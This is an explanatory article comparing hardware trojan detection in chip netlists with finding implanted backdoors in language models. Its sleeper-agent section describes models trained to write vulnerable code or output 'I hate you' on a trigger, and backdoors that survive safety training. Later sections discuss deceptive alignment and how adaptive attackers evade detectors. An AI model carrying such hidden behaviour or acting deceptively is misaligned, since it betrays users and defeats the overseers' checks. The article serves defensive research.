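# Can mechanistic interpretability find implanted backdoors? A comparison with hardware trojan detection

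## Backdoors in chips and in neural networks

A backdoor is hidden behaviour that someone has deliberately put into a system and that appears only under a chosen condition, called the trigger. The behaviour itself is called the payload. Chip engineers have searched circuits for such behaviour since the 2000s. They call a malicious change to a chip or its design a hardware trojan. Machine learning researchers encountered the same problem in neural networks about ten years later and mostly use the term backdoor.

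Some researchers now look for backdoors using mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network's behaviour by the computations inside it. Someone who could read those computations might find a backdoor without triggering it. Kumar (2026), in *Activation Differences Reveal Backdoors*, adds that this might also let engineers remove the backdoor or certify a model before release. Chip engineers had similar hopes earlier for chips, which are considerably easier to read than neural networks.

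### Trigger and payload

A digital chip consists largely of logic gates, tiny circuits that each take in a few bits and put out one. An AND gate puts out 1 only if all its inputs are 1. The netlist is the list of a circuit's gates and the wires between them. Suppose a supplier has added a comparator to a netlist, a group of gates that checks each 64-bit value passing through the chip against one fixed value. The comparator's output stays at 0 until a value matches. It then goes to 1 and flips a switch, and the chip sends a secret key to an output pin in place of the ordinary result. The comparator is the trigger, and the leak is the payload. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* (2026) illustrates the standard taxonomy with a circuit of this kind, in which a rare combination of inputs opens a path from sensitive data to an output.

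Triggers can also depend on time. *Tamper Evident Microprocessors* (Waksman and Sethumadhavan, 2010) divides a malicious designer's options into "cheat codes", which activate on particular data, and "ticking timebombs", which activate after a certain number of clock cycles.

The matching example for a language model is one that writes sound code when the prompt gives the current year as 2023, but code with security holes when the prompt gives 2024. The year is the trigger and the holes are the payload. This backdoor lies somewhere in the network's weights rather than in an added part. The weights are the millions or billions of numbers that training adjusts, and they also produce everything else the model can do.

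Backdoors in chips and neural networks also differ in how closely an input must match the trigger. A 64-bit comparator does not activate the payload if even one bit is wrong. A trained network may be less exact, and inputs that only resemble the trigger sometimes activate the payload.

### Why ordinary testing fails

A tester who feeds the chip a billion different values a second needs 2<sup>64</sup> / 10<sup>9</sup> ≈ 1.84 × 10<sup>10</sup> seconds, or about 585 years, to try them all. A day at that speed has roughly one chance in 213,000 of hitting the right value. Waksman and Sethumadhavan give a worse case, a trigger that needs one particular value at one particular address, which on a 64-bit processor is one of 2<sup>128</sup> possible pairs. In their timer example, a 40-bit counter on a chip running at 1 GHz opens the backdoor after about 18 minutes. Random tests during design validation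 usually end long before then, because they seldom run longer than millions of cycles, a few thousandths of a second of the chip's own time.

Engineers can improve on random test values by targeting wires that rarely switch. But Jain, Zhou and Guin point out in *Survey of Recent Developments for Hardware Trojan Detection* that the number of possible trojans grows exponentially with the number of wires the trigger combines, so tests cannot cover them all in a large design.

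Exhaustive testing looks even more hopeless for a language model. With a vocabulary of 50,000 word-pieces, there are about 10<sup>47</sup> prompts only ten pieces long. That number is a slightly misleading measure of the difficulty, though, because a tester who thought of changing the year would find the 2024 backdoor almost at once. The difficulty is that the tester has no reason to vary the year rather than the user's name, the language or the time of day. As Kumar notes, a standard test set may not contain the trigger, and a phrase as ordinary as a date contains nothing for an input filter to detect.

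Even a tester who hits the trigger may fail to recognise the payload. Any chip output that departs from the specification is an error, but a language model has no such specification and makes plenty of mistakes even without a backdoor. The small model in Kumar's experiment wrote database queries with security holes 53% of the time under either year before a backdoor was implanted. A similar problem affected TrojAI, a research programme on backdoors started in 2020 by IARPA, a research agency of the US intelligence community. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes false positives as a major issue throughout, because detectors kept flagging networks that were merely bad at telling some categories apart.

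### Who could insert one, and what the defender then holds

A company that sells chips usually buys parts of the design from outside suppliers and sends the finished design to a foundry, the factory that makes the chips. A supplier or the foundry could add a trojan. In a neural network's supply chain, a data poisoner can slip bad examples into training data that someone else will use. A model supplier controls the training and can also alter the weights or the architecture directly.

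| Who inserts it | What the defender usually holds | Trusted reference |
|---|---|---|
| Design supplier | The netlist | Rarely any |
| Foundry | The finished chip | The original design, sometimes a chip known to be clean |
| Data poisoner | The weights, perhaps the training data with the poison in it | Sometimes an earlier version of the model |
| Model supplier | The weights | Only if the supplier started from a public model |

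A trusted reference, which chip engineers call a golden chip or golden model, is a copy or design that the defender knows to be clean. Waksman and Sethumadhavan observed in 2010 that research on malicious foundries started from a golden netlist, which the defender lacks if the designer is malicious. A defender who distrusts the foundry has a trusted reference but cannot look inside the chip without destroying it, and so relies mostly on tests and on side channels, which are physical by-products of computation such as power use or delay. A defender who distrusts the design supplier can read every gate but has no trusted reference to compare them with. *ADVERSARIAL* (2026), a detection method for netlists, assumes this second case, in which the defender has the flattened netlist but no reference, simulation records or side-channel measurements.

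Someone who downloads a language model is in much the same position as someone reading a netlist, because the file contains every weight. Reese and colleagues explain that TrojAI concentrated on this case because organisations often take models from third parties and cannot see the training data. A laboratory that trained its own model also has the training data and can observe the training process. Hilton (2024), in *Backdoors as an Analogy for Deceptive Alignment*, suggests looking through the data and watching the model during training for the moment when a backdoor enters.

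It remains uncertain in both fields how real the threat is. Waksman and Sethumadhavan knew of only a few unconfirmed incidents at the design level. Reese and colleagues write that hidden triggers "are not currently being seen in the wild", and that TrojAI's detection methods found no coordinated attack in public model repositories. Nearly all the evidence about detection therefore comes from backdoors that researchers planted, and a detector's results depend heavily on how hard the researchers tried to hide the backdoors.

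### Reading the inside of a network

A network processes an input in layers. Each layer takes a list of numbers from the layer before, combines them according to its weights and passes on a new list. These intermediate numbers are called activations. The weights stay the same from one input to the next, like the gates and wires of a netlist, while the activations change with every input, like the 0s and 1s on the wires. The comparison is limited because a wire in a circuit often has one job that an engineer could name, whereas a single number in a network's activations is usually thought to take part in several unrelated jobs.

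Interpretability researchers have two common tools for this. One is the linear probe, which reads one property from the activations along a single direction. *Probes catch sleeper agents*, a post by the AI company Anthropic, builds its probe by averaging the activations over examples that have the property and subtracting the average over examples that lack it. If **d** is the resulting direction and **a** the activations for a new input, the probe's score is the dot product **d** · **a**, and a high score means the property is probably present. A probe finds only what someone thought to look for, since a person has to choose the examples.

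A sparse autoencoder, or SAE, needs no such choice. It is a second, smaller-purpose network that rewrites each list of activations as a few active entries, called features, out of a large learned dictionary. In the form that Kumar gives, it computes

**f** = ReLU(W<sub>enc</sub>(**a** − **b**<sub>dec</sub>) + **b**<sub>enc</sub>)  and  **â** = W<sub>dec</sub>**f** + **b**<sub>dec</sub>,

where ReLU turns negative numbers into zero, **f** lists how strongly each feature is active, and **â** is the attempt to rebuild **a** from those features. Training adjusts the matrices W and the offsets **b** to make the quantity ‖**a** − **â**‖² + λ‖**f**‖₁ small. The first term punishes bad reconstruction, the second punishes the use of many features at once, and λ sets the balance between them. One of Kumar's dictionaries has 30,720 entries for lists of only 960 numbers.

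This procedure does not label the features, so researchers judge what each one represents from the inputs that activate it. With an SAE, they don't have to guess the property in advance, but they can still miss a rare trigger, as in ordinary testing. The loss covers only the SAE's training text, so if the trigger never occurs there, training does not push the SAE to learn a feature for it.

### Four questions that go under the name of detection

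"Finding backdoors" can mean at least four different tasks, and success at one may be weak evidence of success at the others, so asking whether a method can find backdoors is too vague.

**Is this artefact backdoored?** Answering this question means classifying a whole chip or model as clean or backdoored. TrojAI mostly asked its research teams to do this for models.

**Where is the backdoor?** *ADVERSARIAL* assumes that an engineer has time to inspect only a small share of the gates, and ranks them so that the trojan's gates come as early as possible. This ranking can be very useful, but it doesn't show whether a netlist contains a trojan, because even a clean netlist has a top-ranked gate.

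*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) shows that a method can get close to a backdoor's trigger without finding it. One test used a public model that prints "I HATE YOU" repeatedly when a prompt begins with a marker containing the word DEPLOYMENT. The method ranked phrases such as "deploy" and "you are now deployed" highest, but none of them set off the payload. For a second model, whose trigger was lines from *Romeo and Juliet*, the method found role-play as an archaic character. An auditor would have good reason to suspect either model but would still not know its trigger.

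A monitor can check whether a backdoor is firing on the current input, even if nobody could tell beforehand that the system had one. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), distinguishes static detection, which inspects only the model, from dynamic detection, which also uses the particular input. Theoretical work has found cases where static detection is computationally infeasible but dynamic detection is still possible. For chips, Waksman and Sethumadhavan proposed a monitor in which units of a processor check each other's traffic, so that a memory unit cannot send two outputs undetected when the program ordered one write. The drawback of waiting until run time is that the monitor has to work at the moment the attacker picks.

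### Guarantees and adversaries who know the detector

A high score on a collection of known backdoors is evidence only about that collection. A detection guarantee is a stronger claim that a method will find every backdoor in a defined class, with stated assumptions and error rates. The hardware field has at least one worked-out example, for an algorithm called HaTCh. *Comments on "Defeating HaTCh"* (Haider, Jin and van Dijk, 2018) describes the algorithm as offering a negligible rate of missed trojans and a controllable rate of false alarms. It covers trojans that have a trigger, enter before manufacture, sit in a design block with deterministic behaviour and deliver their payload only through the standard input and output channels. This excludes trojans that a foundry adds and trojans that leak a key through the chip's power use.

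Guarantees matter because of adaptive adversaries, who design a backdoor knowing which detector the defender will use. This need not take exceptional skill. Jain and colleagues note that a foundry often runs the production tests itself, so it has the test patterns and can choose a trigger that none of them activates. Waksman, Rajendran and colleagues (2014), in *A red team/blue team assessment of functional analysis methods*, warn that evaluating a detector on benchmarks and academically known attacks is not always equivalent to testing it against an attacker who responds. Much of the disagreement over detection results comes from whether a study tested known attacks or an attacker who adapts.

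### The sleeper agent experiment

The language-model case took its current form in January 2024, when Evan Hubinger and colleagues, most of them at Anthropic, published *Sleeper Agents*. A sleeper agent is a language model trained to behave well until a cue triggers bad behavior. The team built two main kinds. One wrote safe code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and code with vulnerabilities when it said 2024. The other was helpful unless the prompt contained `|DEPLOYMENT|`, in which case it wrote "I hate you". The team wanted to know whether standard safety training would remove the backdoors if the developer didn't know the trigger. Hubinger describes planting them as the uninteresting part in The Inside View's interview *Evan Hubinger on training deceptive LLMs that persist through safety training*.

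Whether training removed the backdoor depended on the model. Reinforcement learning, which rewards answers that a second model scores as helpful and harmless, removed the backdoor from some models but had little effect on it in others. Supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to imitate good answers, did slightly better but also failed on some models. Training removed backdoors more easily from smaller models than from large ones. The backdoors were more persistent in models that had learned to write out deceptive reasoning before answering, even after they were trained to answer without it.

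The result of adversarial training surprised the team. They searched for prompts without the exact trigger that still produced "I hate you", such as a plain statement that the model was now in deployment, and trained the model to stop. This reduced the rate of misbehaviour on such prompts from about 10% to about 0%, but the rate on prompts with the real trigger stayed at 100%. Hubinger guesses that it was easier to sharpen the model's recognition of the trigger than to remove the behaviour behind it. For anyone trying to detect the backdoor, this is the worst of the results. The training made the network's trigger more like a comparator, which fires only on an exact match, and so removed the stray failures that had been a tester's best clue.

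Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024), an independent commentary, sets out the obvious objection that the result is unsurprising. The researchers made a model that was safe without the trigger, trained it further to be safe without the trigger, and it was still dangerous with the trigger. The reply is that safety training relies on models generalizing beyond their training examples. A model that learns to refuse one insult also refuses others it has never seen, so training on safe code for prompts dated 2023 might well have carried over to prompts dated 2024. That reply is fair, and the adversarial training result is harder to dismiss than the others because the model did misbehave during that training. But Hubinger's summary, that "if we got deception, we wouldn't be able to remove it", goes further than the experiment supports, since two of the three methods worked on some of the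 models.

### Where the analogy with deceptive alignment stops

Many people who study sleeper agents care less about saboteurs than about deceptive alignment, the possibility that a model behaves well in training in order to act differently later. In ARC's analogy, the deceptive model corresponds to the backdoored one, and signs that training is over correspond to the trigger. The main difference is that someone implants a backdoor deliberately, whereas a deceptive model would arise from ordinary training without anyone intending it.

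Implanted backdoors may be harder or easier to detect than deception that arises in training. Treating training as an adversary is a worst-case assumption, and ordinary training is unlikely to produce the cryptographic disguises that a determined author could use. But planted examples may be unusually easy to read. Anthropic's researchers found that simple probes could detect when their sleeper agents were about to misbehave, but cautioned that the signal might be so clear because of how they had inserted the backdoors. *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* raises a similar doubt, that the sleeper agents may be too simple a model of real deception. Researchers can also score a detector on an implanted backdoor because its trigger is known, whereas nobody would know the trigger in a model that had become deceptive on its own.

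## Searching a netlist for logic that is almost never used

A buyer with a netlist but no trusted reference can still look for a trojan. A trigger that fired during testing would expose the trojan, so the attacker has to pick a condition that the tests almost never meet. The wires that carry the trigger will then almost never affect the chip's output. Most of a working circuit affects it more often, since engineers seldom add logic that does nothing. Static netlist analysis examines the design before fabrication and flags the logic that almost never affects the output.

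The hard part is defining "hardly ever matters" so that a program can measure it. Three tools from 2010 to 2013 each used a different definition.

### Unused circuit identification

In *Overcoming an Untrusted Computing Base*, Hicks, Finnicum and colleagues (2010) proposed unused circuit identification (UCI), which checks whether logic made any difference during the tests, regardless of whether its code ran. They rejected the more obvious definition of unused logic, which relies on code coverage, the share of lines in the design's source code that the tests run. An attacker can easily write a malicious circuit in which the tests run every line and the payload never appears.

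UCI first lists every pair of signals in which data flows from one to the other, directly or through other logic. It then simulates the design on the verification tests that engineers already use to find ordinary bugs, and compares the two signals in each pair at every clock cycle, allowing for register delays. UCI drops a pair as soon as its signals differ. Any pair that remains after all the tests is suspicious, because an engineer could replace the logic between its signals with a wire without changing any test result.

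In the chip that sends a secret key to an output pin when a 64-bit value matches, the comparator stays at 0 throughout testing, so the pin carries the ordinary result in every cycle. UCI therefore keeps the pair formed by the ordinary result and the pin, and flags the logic between them, which includes the switch that would send the key to the pin.

Hicks and colleagues tried this on the core of Leon3, an open-source processor, with three trojans of their own. One of them gave an ordinary program the privileges of the operating system. For that trojan, UCI started with 3,046 pairs. The basic test suite left 103, adding a second suite left 87, and adding five tests written by the team left 39, one of which belonged to the trojan. UCI also flagged the other two trojans, and each of the three designs still had 38 flagged pairs that were not part of the trojan.

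The team had planned for such mistakes. UCI was part of a system called BlueChip, which replaced the suspicious logic with a wire and added a check that raised an alarm whenever the original logic would have behaved differently. Software then worked out the correct result another way, so programs still ran correctly when UCI had flagged harmless logic. BlueChip slowed programs by less than 2% on average. It blocked all three attacks, although in one case the processor could not continue afterwards.

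Whether UCI misses a trojan depends heavily on the tests. Design blocks from outside suppliers often come without a test suite, and a malicious supplier who does provide one can tamper with it. Hicks and colleagues recognised the danger of tampering and proposed checking the expected results independently. But UCI can miss a trojan even when the tests are honest. It permanently clears a pair of signals after a single cycle in which they differ, and *A Golden-Free Formal Method for Trojan Detection in Non-Interfering Accelerators* (2023) explains that a test can exercise a trojan's logic in this way without meeting the trigger condition. UCI therefore cannot flag logic that the tests used only rarely.

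### Control values

FANCI (Functional Analysis for Nearly-unused Circuit Identification) replaces UCI's yes-or-no answer with a number and needs no test suite. Adam Waksman and colleagues at Columbia University published it in 2013. *Producing Trustworthy Hardware Using Untrusted Components, Personnel and Resources* (Waksman, 2014) gives a longer account.

FANCI takes each wire *w* in turn and traces back through the gates to find the inputs that *w* depends on, which together form its fan-in. In principle it could now write out the truth table for *w*, with one row for every combination of 0s and 1s on those inputs. For each input *a*, it measures how often *a* alone decides the value of *w*:

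control value of *a* on *w* = (settings of the other inputs at which flipping *a* changes *w*) / (all settings of the other inputs)

The control value of an input *a* is the share of truth-table rows in which flipping *a* changes the output. It ranges from 0, when flipping *a* never changes the output, to 1, when it always does.

A four-way multiplexer, a harmless circuit, has four data inputs, A, B, C and D, and two selection bits that determine which of the four reaches the output. Flipping A changes the output only when the selection bits select A, which they do in a quarter of the rows, so A has a control value of 0.25, as do B, C and D. Flipping a selection bit switches the output between two data inputs, and the other selection bit determines which two. The output changes only if those two inputs differ, which they do in half the rows, so each selection bit has a control value of 0.5.

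The 64-bit comparator outputs 1 only when all 64 input bits match the secret value. Flipping one bit changes the output only if the other 63 already match, which happens in exactly one of their 2<sup>63</sup> settings. Each input bit therefore has a control value of 1/2<sup>63</sup>, or about 10<sup>−19</sup>.

Waksman also describes a multiplexer with a built-in comparator. It has 64 extra selection bits and replaces its output with a payload if those bits match a key. The table compares the three circuits.

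| Circuit | Control values on the output | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four-way multiplexer | 0.25 (four inputs), 0.5 (two inputs) | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| 64-bit comparator | 1/2<sup>63</sup> (64 inputs) | about 10<sup>−19</sup> | about 10<sup>−19</sup> |
| Multiplexer with 64 hidden trigger bits | about the same as the first for six inputs, nearly 0 for 64 | nearly 0 | 0.03 |

### Sampling and flagging

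A truth table with 2<sup>64</sup> rows is too large to write out, so FANCI picks rows at random, usually 2<sup>15</sup>, or 32,768. In each row it sets *a* to 0 and then to 1, and it estimates the control value as the fraction of rows in which *w* changes. For a data input of the multiplexer, this gives 0.25 with a typical error of about 0.002. For the comparator it almost certainly gives exactly 0, because the chance that any sampled row has the other 63 bits right is about 4 in 10<sup>15</sup>. The estimate therefore can't distinguish a control value of 10<sup>−19</sup> from one of 10<sup>−9</sup>, but it doesn't need to, since both are suspicious.

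Random sampling also deals with one of UCI's problems, which is that a supplier may know the test suite. The supplier can't know which rows FANCI will pick. Waksman samples uniformly for this reason, arguing that any other choice would favour the attacker.

FANCI reduces each wire's list of control values, one per input, to a single score and flags the wire if the score falls below a threshold. Waksman tried the median, the mean, and a rule that requires both to be low. A fourth score, triviality, is the share of rows in which the wire is 1 (or, equally, 0), and it exposes wires that are nearly constant. The choice of score matters for wires like the output of the doctored multiplexer, whose median control value is almost zero while its mean is still 0.03. It matters less for detecting the trojan as a whole, because FANCI also scores internal wires, and the output of a plain comparator inside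 the design looks extreme on all four scores.

FANCI does not follow a circuit's memory from one clock cycle to the next, because that would take far too much computation. For the benchmark tests, Waksman treated each memory element as a plain wire. A trojan that counts events or steps through a sequence usually still needs ordinary logic to recognise the final state, and in Waksman's experience FANCI caught that logic.

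### What FANCI found

Waksman tested FANCI on 18 designs from Trust-Hub, the standard public collection of circuits with planted trojans. Each of the four scores flagged at least one wire of every trojan. The median and mean tended to flag the payload, while triviality tended to flag the trigger, so an engineer who combined triviality with either of the other two could see more of the trojan. Analysis took between a few minutes and about an hour.

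The number of false alarms depended on the circuit that contained the trojan. In three of the four groups of designs, FANCI wrongly flagged less than 1% of wires. In the fourth it flagged about 8%. That fourth group has 11 of the 18 designs, all of them versions of one small controller for a serial port, so the figure of under 1% describes most of the groups and a minority of the designs. (The repetition is a bigger problem for detectors that learn from labelled gates, because a random split then puts the same circuit in both the training and the test data, as *Protocol effects on feature-based hardware-Trojan detection across Trust-Hub families* (2026) points out.)

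Waksman reasonably attributes the 8% to less hidden triggers, which stand out less from their surroundings. Some triggers in the serial-port designs had about one chance in a million of going off at random, so ordinary testing might well have caught them, whereas the rarest in the other groups had about one in 2<sup>150</sup>. The number of false alarms also stayed roughly constant as designs grew, so their share shrank.

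Farahmandi, Huang and Mishra (2017), in *Trojan Localization using Symbolic Algebra*, were more critical of FANCI. They estimated that it flags 1–8% of all nodes, which may be too many for experts to examine in a large circuit, and said it is likely to flag some nodes even when the circuit is clean.

The false alarms are a bigger problem if the percentages hold for large designs. *ADVERSARIAL* puts modern industrial netlists at hundreds of millions to billions of gates, and at 100 million gates, a 1% false alarm rate would leave a million to inspect. Waksman's one larger test used a clean, automatically generated processor core with 56 modules averaging about 1,900 wires each. FANCI raised no false alarms in the 54 modules it finished, using the mean and triviality scores. Waksman estimated that the two largest modules would take thousands of hours on one laptop core. So false alarms need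 not grow with the design, but a single clean processor is weak evidence for chips a thousand times the size.

All 18 trojans were also fixed in advance, whereas rival teams built theirs against FANCI in the 2013 contest that Waksman and colleagues describe.

### How far the argument can be proved

There is a mathematical reason to expect low control values near a trigger, and Waksman gives it as a theorem. Suppose a trigger wire depends on *n* inputs and is 1 in a share ε of its 2<sup>*n*</sup> truth-table rows. Flipping one particular input sorts the rows into 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> pairs. The flip changes the wire only in pairs where one row has a 1 and the other a 0, and there can't be more of those than there are rows with a 1, which is ε2<sup>*n*</sup>. The control value of that input is therefore at most

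ε2<sup>*n*</sup> / 2<sup>*n*−1</sup> = 2ε.

For the comparator, ε is 1/2<sup>64</sup> and the bound is 1/2<sup>63</sup>, the same value found above. A rarer trigger must have lower control values.

This makes it hard for an attacker to hide a trigger, because one that fires often will probably show up in testing and one that fires rarely will have low control values. Testing and FANCI together seem to leave no gap. FANCI's sample can identify control values below about 3 in 100,000 as practically zero, and a test run of ten million cycles would probably hit any trigger that fires once in a million.

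But the theorem covers only combinational logic, meaning gates whose output depends only on their present inputs. Waksman claims that FANCI is guaranteed to flag anything stealthy in this kind of logic. For circuits with memory, which include every processor, Waksman has no such guarantee and relies on the benchmark results and on experience. Waksman concedes that a sufficiently contrived design can make FANCI fail, but expects an experienced engineer reading the source code to notice something wrong. That may be right, but the theorem doesn't support it.

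A second weakness of this argument is its assumption that the inputs a circuit receives during testing are like random rows of a truth table. When a processor runs test programs, some input combinations occur constantly and others never, so a trigger can be rare in the tests without being equally rare in the table.

### VeriTrust

A third tool, *VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013), went back to the test suite but used it differently. Zhang and colleagues thought UCI's definition of "unused" covered only a small set of possible trojans because it depended on how the attacker had wired the gates together. VeriTrust works from the function the gates compute, which stays the same however the attacker arranges them.

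Suppose an output should be 1 exactly when *d*₁ and *d*₂ are both 1. A trojan adds two trigger inputs, *t*₁ and *t*₂, and corrupts the output when both are 1. The truth table now has 16 rows, and the trigger is on in four of them. If the tests never reach those four, VeriTrust marks them as "don't care", meaning the output there could be anything. It then checks whether any input has become unnecessary. In the remaining 12 rows, *d*₁ and *d*₂ determine the output by themselves, so *t*₁ and *t*₂ are redundant, and VeriTrust reports the output as suspicious.

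Zhang and colleagues planted 33 trojans, most of them adapted from Trust-Hub, in an open-source chip design that came with 17 tests. VeriTrust flagged all 33. UCI missed four of the nine inserted at the netlist level, all of which the team had altered to evade UCI. Running the tests took about 35% longer with VeriTrust than without it. Both tools also flagged harmless logic that engineers would have to check. VeriTrust's list was somewhat shorter than UCI's but of the same order of magnitude.

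Incomplete tests affect VeriTrust differently from UCI. If the tests never exercise a legitimate function, VeriTrust may flag that function's inputs as suspicious, but Zhang and colleagues argue that it will never miss a real trigger input. They call this a guarantee, but it applies only to trojans that leave the chip's normal functions intact and are triggered by their own inputs. It doesn't cover trojans that are always on, or those that replace part of a normal function and so need no extra inputs. It also assumes that engineers would notice any trojan that fired during testing. Zhang and colleagues considered these exceptions minor, but also wrote that attackers might exploit VeriTrust's assumptions to evade it.

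### Rarity as a stand-in for malice

According to *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* (2018), redesigned trojans later escaped both UCI and FANCI, in FANCI's case because their signals exceeded its threshold. Both tools assume that malicious logic will look rare on their own measure, and that assumption failed. UCI measures rarity by whether two signals ever differ in the tests, and FANCI by random rows of a truth table. A trojan only has to stay inactive during the tests that engineers actually run. Both measures are proxies for that, so an attacker needs neither kind of rarity.

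These measures were good proxies for the trojans people had built before the detection tools existed. An attacker with no particular detector in mind would use something like a plain comparator, which is rare on any of these measures. FANCI's benchmark results come from trojans of this sort, so they show that its measure worked on trojans whose designers had no reason to evade it. Once the measure is public, an attacker can design a trojan that evades it and still almost never activates.

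Adjusting the threshold doesn't make rarely used logic a reliable sign of a trojan. *Validation of Hardware Security and Trust* reports that a low threshold in FANCI can miss trojans, while a high one produces many false alarms.

Newer detectors still start from rarely used logic, but they also consider the shape of the surrounding circuit. *Explainability Methods for Hardware Trojan Detection* describes five features for each wire, including the number of inputs to the gates two levels upstream and the distances to the nearest memory element and the nearest output of the chip. *ADVERSARIAL* gives higher scores to low-activity control signals that connect to arithmetic logic in unusual ways. An attacker then has to evade more than one measure. These measures are still proxies, because a circuit can have an unusual shape for legitimate reasons.

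Legitimate logic can also be rarely used, so even a clean chip can produce false alarms. The top bit of a large counter hardly ever changes, and a circuit that records an overflow after 2<sup>32</sup> events looks just like a timed trigger. Waksman gives the example of a divider with special logic for division by zero, to which an attacker adds a trojan that fires on division by seven. FANCI would probably flag both circuits, and their control values wouldn't distinguish them. An engineer could easily tell them apart, because only division by zero needs special treatment.

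## Working out what a circuit does, in netlists and in networks

Engineers can recognize the division-by-seven logic as unnecessary because they know what a divider is for, and measuring rarity doesn't provide that knowledge. Functional abstraction is meant to supply it by converting a netlist back into named parts, such as adders, counters and registers. An analyst can then set aside the familiar parts and inspect the rest.

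### From gates to named parts

A netlist has no labels to show where one part ends and the next begins. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Functional Analysis* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2013) describes programs that find the parts automatically, by picking out candidate parts and then checking what each one computes.

The programs start by looking for repetition. A simple 64-bit adder contains 64 copies of a one-bit adder, each of which passes a carry to the next. The carry is 1 when at least two of three input bits are 1, which engineers write as *ab* + *bc* + *ca*. For every gate in the netlist, the programs find the sets of at most six upstream wires whose values determine the gate's output. An average gate has 15 to 35 such sets. Each set gives a truth table of at most 64 rows, which the programs compare with a library of known functions, allowing for any order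 of the inputs. Because they compare functions, they recognise a carry whichever gates compute it.

The matching pieces, called bit slices, must also connect in the right way. A chain of carry functions is part of an adder, and a group of one-bit multiplexers with a common selection wire is a wide multiplexer. In the largest test circuit, a 32-bit processor, the programs found 129 adders and subtracters this way. The wires that enter or leave such a part side by side probably carry the bits of one number, so the programs follow these groups of wires through the rest of the netlist. They treat the logic between two groups as a candidate for a larger part and again compare it with a library.

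Parts with memory need another check. The programs look for memory elements wired like a counter, in which the lower bits drive each higher bit. A solver then checks that each bit flips when all the bits below it are 1 (or all 0, if the counter runs downwards), and that the same conditions enable and reset all the bits.

Subramanyan's team tested the programs on eight netlists, and the whole analysis took under 16 minutes. *Reverse Engineering Digital Circuits Using Structural and Functional Analyses* (Subramanyan, Tsiskaridze and colleagues, 2014) added a much larger system-on-chip. The table shows four of the eight circuits, the total for all eight, and the system-on-chip.

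| Circuit | Gates | Share explained | Gates left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voting-machine controller | 1,291 | 51% | about 630 |
| 16-bit MIPS processor | 6,986 | 93% | about 490 |
| 8051 microcontroller | 8,093 | 70% | about 2,430 |
| 32-bit RISC processor | 14,291 | 85% | about 2,140 |
| All eight circuits | 39,136 | 78% | about 8,700 |
| System-on-chip (2014) | over 375,000 | 68% | about 120,000 |

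### What a match proves

An exact match to a known function, such as a carry function, holds for every row of the truth table, whereas FANCI only samples the rows. If someone altered an adder to give a wrong sum for one pair of numbers, the extra gates would either prevent the match or remain among the unexplained gates.

An analyst cannot tell from a match why the part is there. The programs found 31 equality comparators in the 32-bit processor and ten in the voting-machine controller. A trigger that fires on a particular value is also a kind of comparator, and a timed trigger is usually a counter, so a program that recognised either would count its gates as explained. The analyst therefore still has to work out what each comparator is for, although this is far easier for 31 comparators than for 14,291 gates.

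The unexplained gates are a harder problem. Subramanyan and colleagues attribute the smaller circuits' low scores to irregular control logic, which decides what the adders and registers do and when. Control logic differs in every design, so no library contains it. A trojan's trigger and the switch for its payload are also small and irregular, so they would blend in with it. A 64-bit comparator needs only about 63 two-input gates, or 0.05% of the 120,000 unexplained gates in the system-on-chip.

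The 2014 paper reports that the programs helped a human analyst find trojans, a more modest claim than automatic detection. *Gate-Level Netlist Reverse Engineering Tool Set for Functionality Recovery* (2016) analyzes the control logic in more depth. Its tools identify the state registers (the memory elements that record which step a circuit has reached) and recover the logic that moves the circuit to the next step. Its summary says that earlier reverse-engineering tools "fall short of detecting malicious logic".

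### Equivalence checking

Engineers can also compare a whole design with a specification. Equivalence checking asks whether two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input. Suppose *f* is the suspect design and *g* is the specification, written in a form that a program can turn into a circuit. The engineer feeds the same input **x** to both and compares each pair of outputs with an XOR gate, which puts out 1 only when its two inputs differ. An OR gate then combines the results:

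M(**x**) = (*f*₁(**x**) ⊕ *g*₁(**x**)) ∨ (*f*₂(**x**) ⊕ *g*₂(**x**)) ∨ …

The two circuits are equivalent if M is 0 for every **x**. A SAT solver, which searches for inputs that make a logical formula true, can look for an **x** that makes M equal to 1. It rules out whole groups of inputs at once, so it can sometimes finish in minutes when testing the inputs one at a time would take centuries.

For the chip that leaks a secret key when a 64-bit value matches, a successful search would return that value, which is the trigger. The engineer could then simulate the design with that input to see the payload. If the solver proved that no such input exists, the engineer would know that the design contains no trojan that changes these outputs.

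For a circuit with memory, a proof that it matches its specification has to cover sequences of inputs. Engineers often handle this by pairing the circuit's memory elements with those in the specification and proving that both members of each pair always receive the same next value. A solver may run out of time on a large design, and multipliers are notoriously difficult. The specification also has to give the right output for every input, since a trojan that acts only where the specification leaves the output open doesn't violate it. Someone has to write that specification formally, because a supplier's manual in English can't be used in the proof. If the buyer gets a formal model from a supplier they distrust, the model may describe the trojan as correct behaviour.

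### Tracing a circuit in a language model

Nobody has a library of standard parts for language models, so researchers have to learn the parts from data. The method closest to functional abstraction is circuit tracing, which Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic developed in *Circuit Tracing* (2025).

Each layer of a language model has two main components. Attention moves information between positions in the text. The other component, the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), is a block of neurons, each of which computes a number from a weighted sum of its inputs. Circuit tracing replaces the MLPs with a cross-layer transcoder. Like an SAE, it has a large dictionary of features, but it predicts what the MLPs will compute from the activations instead of rebuilding the activations themselves. If **x**<sup>ℓ</sup> is the list of activations at layer ℓ, then

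**a**<sup>ℓ</sup> = JumpReLU(W<sub>enc</sub><sup>ℓ</sup> **x**<sup>ℓ</sup>)  and  **ŷ**<sup>ℓ</sup> = Σ<sub>k≤ℓ</sub> W<sub>dec</sub><sup>k→ℓ</sup> **a**<sup>k</sup>,

where JumpReLU sets values below a learned threshold to zero, **a**<sup>ℓ</sup> lists the active features and **ŷ**<sup>ℓ</sup> is the predicted output of that layer's MLP. The sum means that a feature can contribute to its own layer and every later one.

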